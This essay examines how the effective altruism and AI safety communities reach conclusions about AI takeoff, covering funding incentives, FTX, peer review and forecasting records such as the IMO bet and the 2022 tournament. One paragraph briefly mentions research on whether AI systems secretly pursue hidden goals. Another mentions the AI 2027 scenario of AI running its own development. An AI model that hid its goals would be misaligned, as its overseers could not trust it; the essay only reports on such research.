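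Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp had a much worse experience with their 2021 paper "Democratising Risk". They argued that the study of existential risk lacked rigorous methods and depended too heavily on one group's values. They showed drafts to more than 20 people, choosing about half because they expected them to disagree, and published the 28th version. Cremer wrote that they lost sleep, friends, collaborators and mentors over it. Some reviewers carefully improved the arguments, but others, often senior scholars, tried to prevent publication. According to Cremer, these scholars mostly feared that the paper would offend funders and that critics of the movement's central figures would no longer get grants.

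Cremer and Kemp said they did not know whether these fears were justified. MacAskill replied publicly that he was sorry about what had happened and would be excited to fund detailed criticism of effective altruism's ideas. He may well have meant it, but fear of losing a grant can silence people even if no funder would punish them. A researcher who lives on an $80,000 grant and sees a 10% chance that a paper will cost them the next one faces an expected loss of $8,000, and may gain very little from publishing. If most people reason this way, funders will see equally little open criticism whether or not they would punish it.

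Coefficient Giving could partly settle the matter by using its own records to compare how often it renewed grants to people who had publicly criticised its views and to similar researchers who hadn't. The comparison would be imperfect, because critics might do better or worse work on average, but it would be more informative than a promise from the funder or an anonymous complaint.

It is less clear that philanthropic money favours belief in a *fast* takeoff. A foundation worried about AI will fund research on it, but a researcher can win a grant while expecting takeoff to last twenty years. Open Philanthropy also paid for the 2023 project in which eleven sceptics spent weeks arguing with people who were very concerned about AI. The same year, it held a contest for essays that might change its views. Quintin Pope won one of the top prizes for an essay arguing that human evolution provides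 no evidence for a sudden jump in AI's abilities, which challenges a comparison Yudkowsky has long relied on.

Commercial money may push more directly towards forecasts of rapid progress. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the company set "a much, much lower bar" for claims about how good AI would become than for claims about its downsides. Another former employee said that policy, communications and legal staff checked papers for anything unflattering, and that people avoided projects they did not expect to be allowed to publish. If this is typical, outsiders who estimate the speed of AI research from companies' publications are using a biased sample.

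### What FTX says about judgement

FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, and a jury later convicted its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, of fraud. His Future Fund, which had begun giving large sums to effective altruist causes, closed. Cowen thought the collapse had a lesson for predictions about AI. He wrote that hardly anyone connected with the Future Fund had seen the threat to its existence, although they were as close to it as anyone could be. He therefore doubted their ability to foresee dangers to humanity, which are more complex and much further away.

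Some people had raised doubts in time. Earlier in 2022, effective altruists had held a contest for criticism of their movement. One pseudonymous entry, which won no prize, warned about conflicts of interest and taking money from cryptocurrency billionaires. According to the anonymous critics, other users heavily downvoted a related comment that gave reasons to be wary of Bankman-Fried, and its author eventually deleted it. In 2023, Time magazine reported that people who had worked with Bankman-Fried had warned several of the movement's leaders about his conduct years earlier. Those warnings concerned his character and management, not the fraud for which he was later convicted.

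The 2026 defence replies that most people thought Bankman-Fried was a nice philanthropist, and that the markets did not anticipate the fraud either. This is reasonable, since he also fooled professional investors who had a great deal of money at stake. Suppose a community with good judgement would have missed the fraud 80% of the time, and one with poor judgement 95% of the time. Someone who initially thought this community was equally likely to be either kind should, after learning that it missed the fraud, put the chance of poor judgement at only 54%.

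Warnings change this calculation. If a community with good judgement would have dismissed specific warnings 40% of the time and one with poor judgement 90% of the time, the chance of poor judgement rises to 69%. How much FTX should count as evidence of poor judgement therefore depends on what the warnings said and who heard them. Even without suspecting a crime, people could have seen the risk of relying on one donor from an industry where prices can halve in a month.

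Even so, little of this bears on whether AI research will speed itself up. Bankman-Fried deliberately hid what he did, whereas nobody is hiding the value of *r*. The people who failed to look closely at a generous donor were also mostly not the people who estimate returns to research. But how a community treats unwelcome warnings may matter in both cases. If effective altruists ignore objections from people who seem hostile or unimportant, they could ignore a good objection to a fast takeoff.

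### Blogs in place of journals

An academic journal normally sends a paper to at least two specialists before publishing it. They can recommend changes or rejection, and they are usually anonymous, so they can be blunt. Thorstad contrasts this system, called peer review, with the way effective altruists publish much of their work, which is to post an essay on a forum where anyone may comment afterwards. When a foundation does commission reviews, it often tells the author who the reviewers are, and bad reviews rarely stop publication. A reader who doesn't know the subject has no easy way to tell which claims a qualified person has checked.

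AI safety researchers have long published work without outside review. The survey *AI safety* (2020) noted that researchers published many interesting ideas only in preprints (papers posted without review), blog posts or the comments below them. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) limited its review to peer-reviewed research and acknowledged that this left out LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, which some communities treat as central.

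In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues argue that the practices that build the AI safety community also produce its knowledge. For example, a student might meet the arguments in a campus reading group, take career advice from the same network, post research on its forum and win one of its prizes without being assessed by anyone outside it. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) highlights their finding that the community relies heavily on trust and reputation. Transformer reports, for instance, that people who want to join the Alignment Forum must first earn "significant trust" from existing members, and that working on AI alignment professionally is not enough.

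Votes partly serve as peer review on the Effective Altruism Forum, which hides comments with low scores. According to the anonymous critics, a popular user's vote can count for up to 16 times as much as a newcomer's. A score of −5 on a comment with 15 votes could therefore come from 13 newcomers who liked it and two established users who strongly disliked it, although it may look as though five people liked it and ten disliked it. The critics praised the forum's existing separate score for agreement with comments, which in principle let readers reward a good comment that they thought was wrong.

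For years Cowen has pressed believers in AI risk to publish. He once complained that nobody had produced a model of it in about twenty years of discussion, and invited them to "join the discourse of science". That was unfair if he meant models of AI development, because several existed, including Davidson's detailed model of how quickly takeoff would happen. He had a better case about outside review, and a good example to support it appeared in 2025.

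In the Marginal Revolution post *Modeling errors in AI doom circles* (2025), Cowen praised a long attack by the blogger titotal on the model behind *AI 2027*. The model extended the trend in the length of tasks AI can complete to forecast when AI would be able to replace the best programmers. The forecasters gave about a 40% probability to a curve on which each doubling of that length takes less time than the one before. If the first doubling took four months and each later one took 10% less time than the previous one, task length would become infinite after 40 months, whether AI started with tasks of one minute or one day. The blogger objected that a forecast built on such a curve hardly depends on how capable AI is now, and that the forecasters had failed to justify choosing the curve.

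Cowen thought this showed why they should have sent the work to a journal. A referee might have found the same problem before *AI 2027* reached a huge audience. But titotal, who also published on a blog, found it within about two months. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, checked the critique for errors, accepted parts of it and promised changes. titotal says in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* that an updated version of the model dealt with some of the objections but most still stood. A journal editor could have refused to publish until the forecasters had answered the rest.

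Some readers of the 2026 defence of effective altruism raised the same case in the comments. One wrote that a bad model can be worse than none, because its numbers give an impression of rigour. Another thought rough numbers were fine as long as nobody called them rigorous, but found the promotion of *AI 2027* far too confident. A third pointed out that the two main forecasters' later model leaves more than a century between their early and late dates for superintelligence. Outside review is useful partly because referees often make authors tone down overconfident claims.

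### Why researchers avoid journals

Thorstad cites a survey in which 93% of researchers disagreed that peer review is unnecessary. He also cites a study of four leading economics journals, in which papers that referees liked more later received more citations. But citations measure what a profession finds useful, and a whole profession can be wrong. Referees also make erratic decisions. In 1982 the psychologists Douglas Peters and Stephen Ceci resubmitted 12 published articles to the journals that had printed them, after changing the authors' names and institutions. Editors and referees recognised only three and rejected eight of the other nine.

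Yudkowsky's account of expert incentives suggests a further reply. If academics win promotion for results that their colleagues already know how to judge, referees will tend to turn away work on machines that don't exist yet. Some evidence supports this. An economist who studies growth reported that journals had rejected his paper on AI and human extinction seven times without sending it to referees, though conference audiences had received it well. When a journal did send it out, one referee complained that the probabilities were subjective and lacked empirical support, which is an odd complaint about an event that could only happen once. But another researcher replied that he had got about ten papers on transformative AI through peer review after many rejections, so academic journals are not closed to the subject.

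The other common excuse is that peer review is slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is "like three years in the rest of the world". That delay is a serious problem for someone testing this month's AI model, but it doesn't explain why the general argument for foom, which people were debating in 2008, went so long without outside review. When Krueger, an AI professor, asked researchers outside universities why they don't publish, some of their reasons were less flattering. They said that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, did not know how to write machine-learning papers, and were too busy.

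Some research on takeoff has now been published in journals. Thorstad's "Against the Singularity Hypothesis" appeared in a philosophy journal. In 2021 the economist William Nordhaus published several tests of whether computing was about to cause explosive growth, and most suggested it was not. Both papers are sceptical, so someone who read only journals would get a rather one-sided picture. Eth and Davidson published their report, the most detailed case for a software intelligence explosion, through Forethought, where Davidson works. Chan and colleagues received comments on their paper from other specialists, but chose for themselves whether to act on the comments.

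Eth and Davidson's best guess for *r* depends on doubling the measured figure twice and then halving it. A referee could not have told them the true value, but a hostile economist might have asked for separate evidence for each step. They were open about these adjustments, so anyone can still ask. Open methods provide some of the benefits of review in much less time. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* therefore proposes requiring researchers to share the materials behind their results and disclose what happened when others tried to find fault with those results.

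In the 1970s several groups of psychologists believed they had taught chimpanzees to form sentences in sign language. Herbert Terrace hoped to prove it with a chimpanzee called Nim. When he reviewed his videotapes, he found that Nim had mostly been imitating his teachers, and he published the opposite conclusion. A paper described in Transformer compares this episode with current research on whether AI systems secretly pursue their own goals. It raises the concern that a close-knit group who expect such behaviour will read too much into what they see. Terrace was also an insider, but he was able to discover his mistake because he had recordings to check.

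### Whether criticism changes anyone's mind

The 2026 defence gives an insider's view of how effective altruists reach their conclusions. Its author, who also works at Forethought, had wondered whether people adopted the movement's main ideas because they were fashionable, but meeting its leaders changed his mind. He found MacAskill and Ord brilliant and extremely careful. He reports that when he raised arguments he had been considering for days, MacAskill responded with strong objections that had never occurred to him. He thinks groups of such people, discussing everything at length before they publish, will usually do well.

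This testimony is useful, but it describes careful people checking one another, and the complaint is that outsiders check them too little. The author also concedes that many effective altruists hold implausible beliefs "imported from Rationalism" with extreme confidence, though he doesn't say which ones. This matters a good deal for foom, because MacAskill's care over a book on ethics would not protect against an error about AI that effective altruists had taken from LessWrong.

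The economist Bryan Caplan, a colleague of Hanson's at George Mason University, praised effective altruists from outside the movement. He wrote on Econlib in January 2022 that their groups were his favourite student groups. He found the members knowledgeable, curious, and more likely to be amused than hostile when he defended a view that would shock a normal audience. He still thought the typical member needed more curiosity and less dogmatism, though the typical student libertarian needed this more.

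Caplan's experience is hard to reconcile with the idea that effective altruists can't bear disagreement. But he said he got on with them so well because the movement rests on several of his "favorite heresies", such as the view that good intentions often lead to bad results. A group can enjoy shocking opinions about education or immigration but be much less relaxed when someone questions its purpose. The anonymous critics similarly found effective altruists very open to technical corrections, such as a claim that one charity deserved a 12% higher rating, but resistant to criticism of the movement's leaders or basic methods.

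Prizes for criticism don't settle which picture is right, because a judge can admire an essay and carry on as before. Finding out whether criticism has any effect requires knowing what people believed before and after hearing it. Before its next contest, a foundation could publish its estimate of the probability of a fast takeoff and say what kinds of evidence would change it. Afterwards it could publish the new estimate and explain any difference. Most entries would rightly have no effect on the estimate, but if no entry ever changed it, people would have good reason to stop submitting them.

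The direction of the changes would matter too. Suppose a forecaster gives a fast takeoff a 60% chance and is about to read an important new argument. If there is an even chance that the argument will raise the estimate to 70%, there must be an even chance that it will lower the estimate to 50%. Otherwise the estimate should already have been different. So a community that reasons well will sometimes become less confident after a debate. A community that became more confident after every debate would probably be finding reasons to dismiss its critics.

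An experiment could test whether effective altruists judge an objection by its content. The anonymous critics said that people with serious doubts had to present them as naive questions, because a direct challenge made them look like outsiders with poor judgement. Researchers could write two versions of one objection to the argument for a fast takeoff, the first in the community's vocabulary and the second in ordinary academic prose. They could send each version to a random half of a group of grantmakers and ask how much it changed their estimates.

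## What the forecasting record shows

A community's track record matters more than how it argues, and some forecasts about AI are now old enough to check. Most of these are about how quickly AI would progress toward human ability. Hardly any forecasts of an intelligence explosion can be checked yet, because no AI does all the work of an AI research team.

Forecasts of a sudden takeoff are especially hard to check, because people who make them can also expect fairly ordinary progress until shortly before it. This exasperated Christiano in a September 2021 conversation that Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky later published. He wanted Yudkowsky to make some "before-end-of-days prediction" about how AI would differ from earlier technologies. Yudkowsky compared this to asking about the effect of *Homo erectus* on global warming. An observer at the time would have measured no effect and learned nothing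 from that about what humans could eventually do.

Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagreed about past surprises. Yudkowsky thought that AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a champion at the board game Go in 2016, should have weakened Christiano's belief in gradual progress. Christiano first estimated that DeepMind's Go programs were about five years ahead of the earlier trend, then recalculated and got about ten. Yudkowsky worried that people who choose a measure of progress after a jump can find one that makes the jump look predictable.

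A bet on takeoff itself would be awkward to settle. In the comments on his February 2022 post *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano gave a 25% chance that the economy would grow by more than 10% a year for four consecutive years before 2045. He was willing to bet on this, but admitted that Yudkowsky could hardly win before 2045 unless the world was about to end, and that winning would then be of little use to him.

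### The 2008 debate, fifteen years on

In 2023 a blogger reviewed the foom debate for predictions that later events had tested. The blogger asked which side's believers would have been more surprised by what happened, and found a fairly clear answer on five questions.

| Question | Hanson's view | Yudkowsky's view | Closer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was Cyc, a huge hand-written database of facts, a promising route to AI? | Yes | No | Yudkowsky |
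| Would AI arrive before computer copies of human brains? | Probably not, by a small margin | Yes | Yudkowsky |
| Could AI systems easily share what they had learned? | Yes, once their designs became similar | No | Hanson |
| Would an improvement to one AI system help others? | Yes | Rarely | Hanson |
| Did AI need vastly more computing power? | Yes, more than new ideas | No, better algorithms mattered far more | Hanson |

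The blogger concluded that Hanson had done a little better, mainly because Yudkowsky had underestimated how much computing power AI would need. Yudkowsky had guessed that a mind about as clever as a person's could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996. But the modern boom in AI began in 2012, when researchers used graphics chips to train a much larger neural network than they otherwise could have, and most progress since has depended on using more and more chips.

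Some readers would have scored the debate differently. They pointed out that two language models can't simply swap knowledge, and that merging models by averaging their internal numbers usually works only if they share an early stage of training. Another reader thought Hanson's admiration for Cyc showed that he expected AI to need separate engineering for many skills. In that case, a single language model that can write poems and computer programs should have surprised him a great deal.

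Yudkowsky has since claimed credit for this last point. He remembered arguing to Hanson that people can design cars although no part of the human brain evolved to do so. The blogger searched the debate for words such as "car" and "cortex" and couldn't find the argument. Yudkowsky did say similar things in the debate and may have made the argument somewhere else, but people easily remember their old predictions as clearer than they were. The blogger advised ignoring anyone who boasts of a great record without pointing to specific predictions.

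Hanson's three wins are evidence against foom. If AI systems can learn from each other's improvements and need enormous numbers of chips, it is harder for one small project to outgrow the rest of the world. The wins are much weaker evidence about a fast takeoff across the whole industry, because none of the five questions was about how steeply returns to AI research diminish. They also aren't three separate successes, since the first two both depend on AI companies settling on similar designs.

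Yudkowsky acknowledged in 2021 that deep learning had "scaled and generalized much faster and earlier" than he had argued to Hanson. He took this as a reminder that events can be more extreme than the part of his theory he feels sure of. That lesson is fair but also convenient, because his theory led him to expect the wrong kind of AI, and this counts against it even if the result is more alarming than the theory implied.

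Hanson's worst miss was his bet that GPT models, the language models behind ChatGPT, would earn less than $1 billion before 2025. He lost easily, since OpenAI alone was taking in several billion dollars a year by then. He had relied on economic ideas tested on many other industries, and he was still badly wrong about how soon AI would become useful. The bet is evidence about his timing, but it tells us little about whether one AI system could get far ahead of the others.

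### A bet on the Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest in which school pupils get two sessions of four and a half hours each to solve six hard problems. In November 2021, while arguing about takeoff, Yudkowsky and Christiano found that they disagreed about when an AI would win a gold medal at the IMO.

Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, under the same time limits as the students, and a 4% chance that one would solve the hardest problem. Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance of gold.

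Christiano gave an AI an 8% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and Yudkowsky gave it 16%. They bet no money, but *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* sets out how the result should affect their reputations. If an AI won gold, someone who had trusted them equally should give Yudkowsky two-thirds of the weight. If no AI did, Christiano's share should rise only to about 52%. Christiano added that it would be reasonable to move less than this, since neither of them had thought about the question very carefully.

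Christiano later set out what would make him concede, in a comment on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a play-money betting market on Manifold. A credible public announcement had to show that a system built before 15 July 2025 had fully solved enough of that year's problems for gold. The system could write its proofs in English or in a formal language, but partly correct answers would get no credit. Its developers couldn't adjust it after seeing the problems, or run it a hundred times and report the best attempt. They could mark the answers themselves if their marking was defensible.

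Yudkowsky's looser wording, "technical capability existing by end of 2025", might also cover an attempt made months after the contest. Christiano said he would have given that version about a 10% chance.

On 12 July 2025, the chance of an AI gold at the International Math Olympiad was 45% on the Manifold market. A week later, OpenAI announced that an experimental language model had reached gold-medal level. OpenAI said the model had worked under the pupils' time limits, without tools or the internet (quoted in Willison, 2025, *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*). Google announced its own result two days later. Both systems scored 35 out of 42, solving the first five problems and failing the sixth (Willison, 2025, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*).

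These results seem to meet Christiano's terms, so Yudkowsky gave the better forecast of the gold medal result. Christiano was right that no AI would solve the hardest problem, which by his definition was the sixth. That problem was a hard one in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging things, and he had also thought it very unlikely that a language model could solve hard problems in that field.

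The gold medal was a smaller advance than it sounds. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* argues that AI could already solve problems as hard as the first five, and that the new systems had mainly become more reliable. Only two other problems since 2000 had received the same difficulty rating as the sixth. Because the set of problems was unusual, earning gold required much less than showing a new ability would have.

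In 2024, Google DeepMind's systems had scored 28 points, one short of gold, although they took up to three days on some problems. Going from near-gold with extra time to gold within the time limit looks fairly gradual. This fits Christiano's picture of takeoff quite well, although he said that public progress in AI mathematics had been at the fast end of what he expected, near the 90th percentile.

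Yudkowsky didn't expect gold either, and gave it a 16% chance. One person who discussed the bet believed that most people working in deep learning would have given a higher figure. Christiano said this made him uneasy, because he had wanted Yudkowsky to be the one with the unusual view. Yudkowsky's forecast was better than Christiano's, but an ordinary deep learning researcher might have done better than both.

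Christiano made this mistake even though he knew the subject well and had been at the Olympiad himself in 2008. At first he thought gold by 2025 was completely out of reach. He raised his estimate within a week just by looking at old problems and the scores that had earned gold, without seeing any new AI. He thought people often overestimate how hard tasks in their own field are for a machine.

### The tournament of 2022

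The largest test of forecasts about AI and other dangers was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were roughly half superforecasters and half specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and disease. They made forecasts for dates from 2024 to 2100. Most of the specialists knew more about the dangers than the superforecasters, who had better forecasting records, though mainly on questions about politics and economics less than two years ahead.

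*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how the tournament worked. Superforecasters and specialists first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in separate teams. The organisers then merged each team of superforecasters with a team of specialists, and the combined teams could debate and forecast again. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on this, and the organisers paid for persuasive explanations as well as accurate forecasts.

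The organisers could not reward forecasters in 2022 for being right about 2100, so for distant dates they rewarded people who accurately predicted what the other participants would say. This is a clever workaround, but someone can be excellent at predicting other participants' answers without knowing anything about the future.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median specialist saw a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause, and the median superforecaster 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI. According to Rose Hadshar, who summarised the AI results with the institute, AI specialists gave a 3% chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100, while superforecasters gave 0.38%. For an AI catastrophe that killed more than a tenth of humanity within five years, they gave 12% and 2.13% respectively.

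The organisers hoped that specialists' knowledge and superforecasters' skill would combine into estimates both groups could accept. But according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants. Some participants blamed the format. One often waited more than a week for a reply and by then had forgotten the original reasoning. Another wanted to set up calls because written comments seemed a poor way to discuss anything so complicated. But when the institute arranged calls for a smaller group in 2023, those participants hardly changed their views either.

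The label "specialist" is also slightly misleading here. About 42% of the specialists had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Half of the specialists also dropped out before the end, compared with only a fifth of the superforecasters. Someone who stays for months of work on human extinction that feels unpaid is probably unusually interested in the subject. The gap therefore partly reflects differences between effective altruists and other people, so it can't measure how much knowledge of AI raises someone's estimate.

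Different expectations about when powerful AI will arrive explain only a small part of the gap. In a survey after the tournament, participants estimated the chance of extinction by 2100 if *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), AI that can fully replace human labour, arrives by 2070. Superforecasters' median answer was 1% and specialists' was 6%. Without that assumption, they had given 0.225% and 2%. The ratio between the two groups' answers fell from about nine to six, so most of the disagreement was about what would happen after AGI arrived.

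The teams discussed takeoff. Hadshar's summary lists two arguments that advanced AI would emerge suddenly: it might improve itself, and recent progress had already been surprisingly sudden. The summary lists no arguments against this. Sceptics on these teams apparently focused more on other steps, such as how an AI could kill millions of people in remote places.

Participants who best predicted other people's answers gave lower estimates of extinction risk. Among AI specialists, the top fifth put the risk from AI at 0.24% instead of 3%. But that was only five people, and superforecasters did better on this measure mainly because they were good at predicting other superforecasters, many of whom they had been talking to for years.

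The exact percentages may depend on how the organisers asked the question. In a separate survey of the public, asking for odds such as "1 in 1,000" instead of a percentage produced estimates of the probability of extinction about a million times lower. One of the institute's employees expected this to affect specialists and superforecasters much less. That is probably right, but even a small part of an effect that large could matter when people are choosing between 0.38% and 3%.

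### The results by 2025

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares the forecasts with the outcomes. Four of the resolved questions were about AI's performance on tests, and the table gives the average probability each group had assigned to what happened.

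| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the IMO by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Giving a 10% chance to something that then happens isn't always a mistake, because about one in ten such things should happen. But the superforecasters gave all four results a chance of about 20% or less, and AI did better than they expected every time. The specialists also underestimated AI, but by less.

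We can use the table to compare the groups the way Christiano compared himself with Yudkowsky. The specialists gave the MATH result 2.3 times the probability that superforecasters did. Multiplying the ratios for all four results gives about 65, which would be strong evidence that the specialists understood AI better if the results were four independent surprises. But all four resulted from rapid improvement in language models. If they amount to one surprise, the ratio is closer to three.

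The specialists' advantage also disappears when we include other subjects. Both groups expected too much from climate technology, and the specialists were further off. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters predicted $4.50, but it actually cost $7.50. The specialists expected machines to capture 60 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did. Perhaps people who study a technology generally expect it to advance quickly, which helped those who studied AI and hurt those who studied carbon capture.

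Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Both did much better than educated members of the public, but the typical individual did not beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. This reflects less badly on the forecasters than it seems to, because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The rules might do badly on a question about takeoff, where the dispute is about whether a trend will break.

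The institute had hoped that short-term accuracy would show whose long-term forecasts to trust, but so far it hasn't. The correlations between participants' accuracy and their estimates of various long-term risks were all close to zero, so neither people who are worried about these risks nor people who aren't can claim that better forecasters agree with them.

Accuracy may still prove informative about long-term risk. With only 38 questions, luck explains much of the difference between people's scores, and most of the questions weren't about AI. A stronger test would compare people's accuracy on AI questions alone with their views on AI risk, but four closely related results are too few for that. A commenter on the institute's announcement noted that some teams and individuals who had done very well in other forecasting contests gave higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster.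 The commenter, who was also more worried than average, admitted that there were only a few such cases and that they might have stood out because they matched the commenter's own view.

The next large group of tournament questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and specialists gave it 9%. That question will be a much better test of what each group understood about AI, although it is also about timing.

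### Forecasts that were too slow and too fast

Superforecasters also underestimated AI outside the tournament. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt arranged for professional forecasters to predict AI's scores on several tests over the following years. They expected about 13% on the MATH test by June 2022, but AI reached 50%. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that superforecasters underestimated progress more than any other group in the experiment did. By the second year, machine-learning researchers' forecasts had improved, but the superforecasters' were still too low. The best forecasts came from Steinhardt and the public forecasting site Metaculus.

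The careful forecasters with excellent records earned them on elections, wars and prices, and their record on AI is worse than that of people who work in the field. This weakens one argument for being calm about takeoff, which is that we should assign a tiny chance to an AI catastrophe if these forecasters do. They may still be right about the long term, but they would have to persuade us with their reasons.

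Researchers who build AI have made the same mistake. Steinhardt had also asked one of his PhD students, Alexander Wei, to forecast how good AI would be at mathematics by July 2025. Wei predicted that AI would score 30% on the MATH test and thought everyone else was too optimistic. He recalled this in July 2025 while announcing that his team's model had reached gold-medal level at the Olympiad, in a statement reproduced in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*.

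Forecasts have become more accurate since, though not on every subject. Epoch AI's review of forecasts for 2025 found that people predicted many test scores fairly closely but greatly underestimated how much money AI companies would earn. Hanson had made the same mistake on a larger scale. People who correctly foresee what a model can do may still misjudge how much customers will pay for it.

In June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute published new forecasts from its regular panel of experts. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the experts would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming it arrives by then, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The panel used a demanding definition, under which AI must outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Superforecasters no longer expect AGI later than experts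 do, as they did in 2022, but the earlier forecasts came from different people answering a different question.

The institute thinks recent test results suggest that the median expert is substantially underestimating AI. That worry is reasonable after the results of 2025, but we can't infer from past underestimates how large a correction to make. Someone who moved every date ten years earlier to compensate would be guessing, and might overcorrect.

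Forecasters who expect very rapid progress can err the other way, by overestimating it. *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over its own development, made many checkable predictions about 2025. Its forecasters expected AI agents to score 85% on a well-known programming test by the middle of that year, but the best models scored about 75% that summer. In "Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions", published in February 2026, two of the forecasters, Lifland and Kokotajlo, estimated that AI was progressing at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They raised this estimate to about 75% in July 2026.

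A year of events in the scenario takes about eighteen months at 65% of its pace and sixteen months at 75%. The scenario reaches superintelligence at the end of 2027, 32 months after its publication. If actual progress stayed at 65% of the scenario's pace throughout, superintelligence would arrive in the spring of 2029. At 75%, it would arrive in late 2028. Critics could fairly say that the forecasters had been too confident about a very aggressive schedule. But many people dismissed the scenario as science fiction in 2025, and anyone who expected progress at a quarter of its pace was further off than the forecasters.

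Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own forecasts, and some of the grades required judgement. They deserve credit for publishing a grade that shows they expected faster progress than occurred. More importantly, the grades cover only the part of the scenario before AI does most of its own research. The intelligence explosion comes later in the scenario, and it depends on assumptions about how much AI will accelerate research.

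### Changing dates

Kokotajlo's dates for AGI moved several times in a year and a half. When *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, his median was 2028, slightly later than in the story. By November he was saying around 2030. In April 2026 he, Lifland and a colleague moved their forecasts earlier in "Q1 2026 Timelines Update". Many others who follow AI made similar changes. New models that reason at length before answering had excited them in early 2025, but some developments in the second half of that year were disappointing. In 2026, AI agents became much more useful for programming.

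Forecasters should change their dates when they learn something important, though critics sometimes treat such changes as proof that nobody knows anything. These forecasts are also very sensitive to a few numbers. In 2025 METR estimated that the length of the tasks AI can complete had been doubling about every seven months. By April 2026, Kokotajlo's group put the doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months. Going from tasks that take a person an hour to tasks that take about six months of full-time work requires ten doublings. That would take nearly six years at seven months per doubling, but only a little over three years at four months. A forecaster who trusts the trend therefore has to move the date two and a half years earlier because of one revised estimate.

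That sensitivity is a good reason to give wide ranges. If someone gives a median of 2029 and considers anything from 2027 to 2045 quite possible, a two-year change in the median is unremarkable. If they had been 90% sure of 2027, the same change would mean they were badly overconfident.

It is harder to tell whether forecasters overreact to the latest news. If they do, their revisions should tend to reverse, moving later after a disappointing model and earlier again after an impressive one. The shift from 2028 to 2030 and back towards earlier dates fits this pattern, but three forecasts are too few to establish a habit. The evidence may also have changed, since progress on long tasks does seem to have sped up.

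The changes were almost entirely about when powerful AI would arrive. People revised those dates because they had new measurements every few months and could tell from each new model whether they had been too early or too late. Forecasts of how fast AI would improve after that have had no such correction, so someone who was wrong about the speed of takeoff in 2008 could still be making the same mistake.
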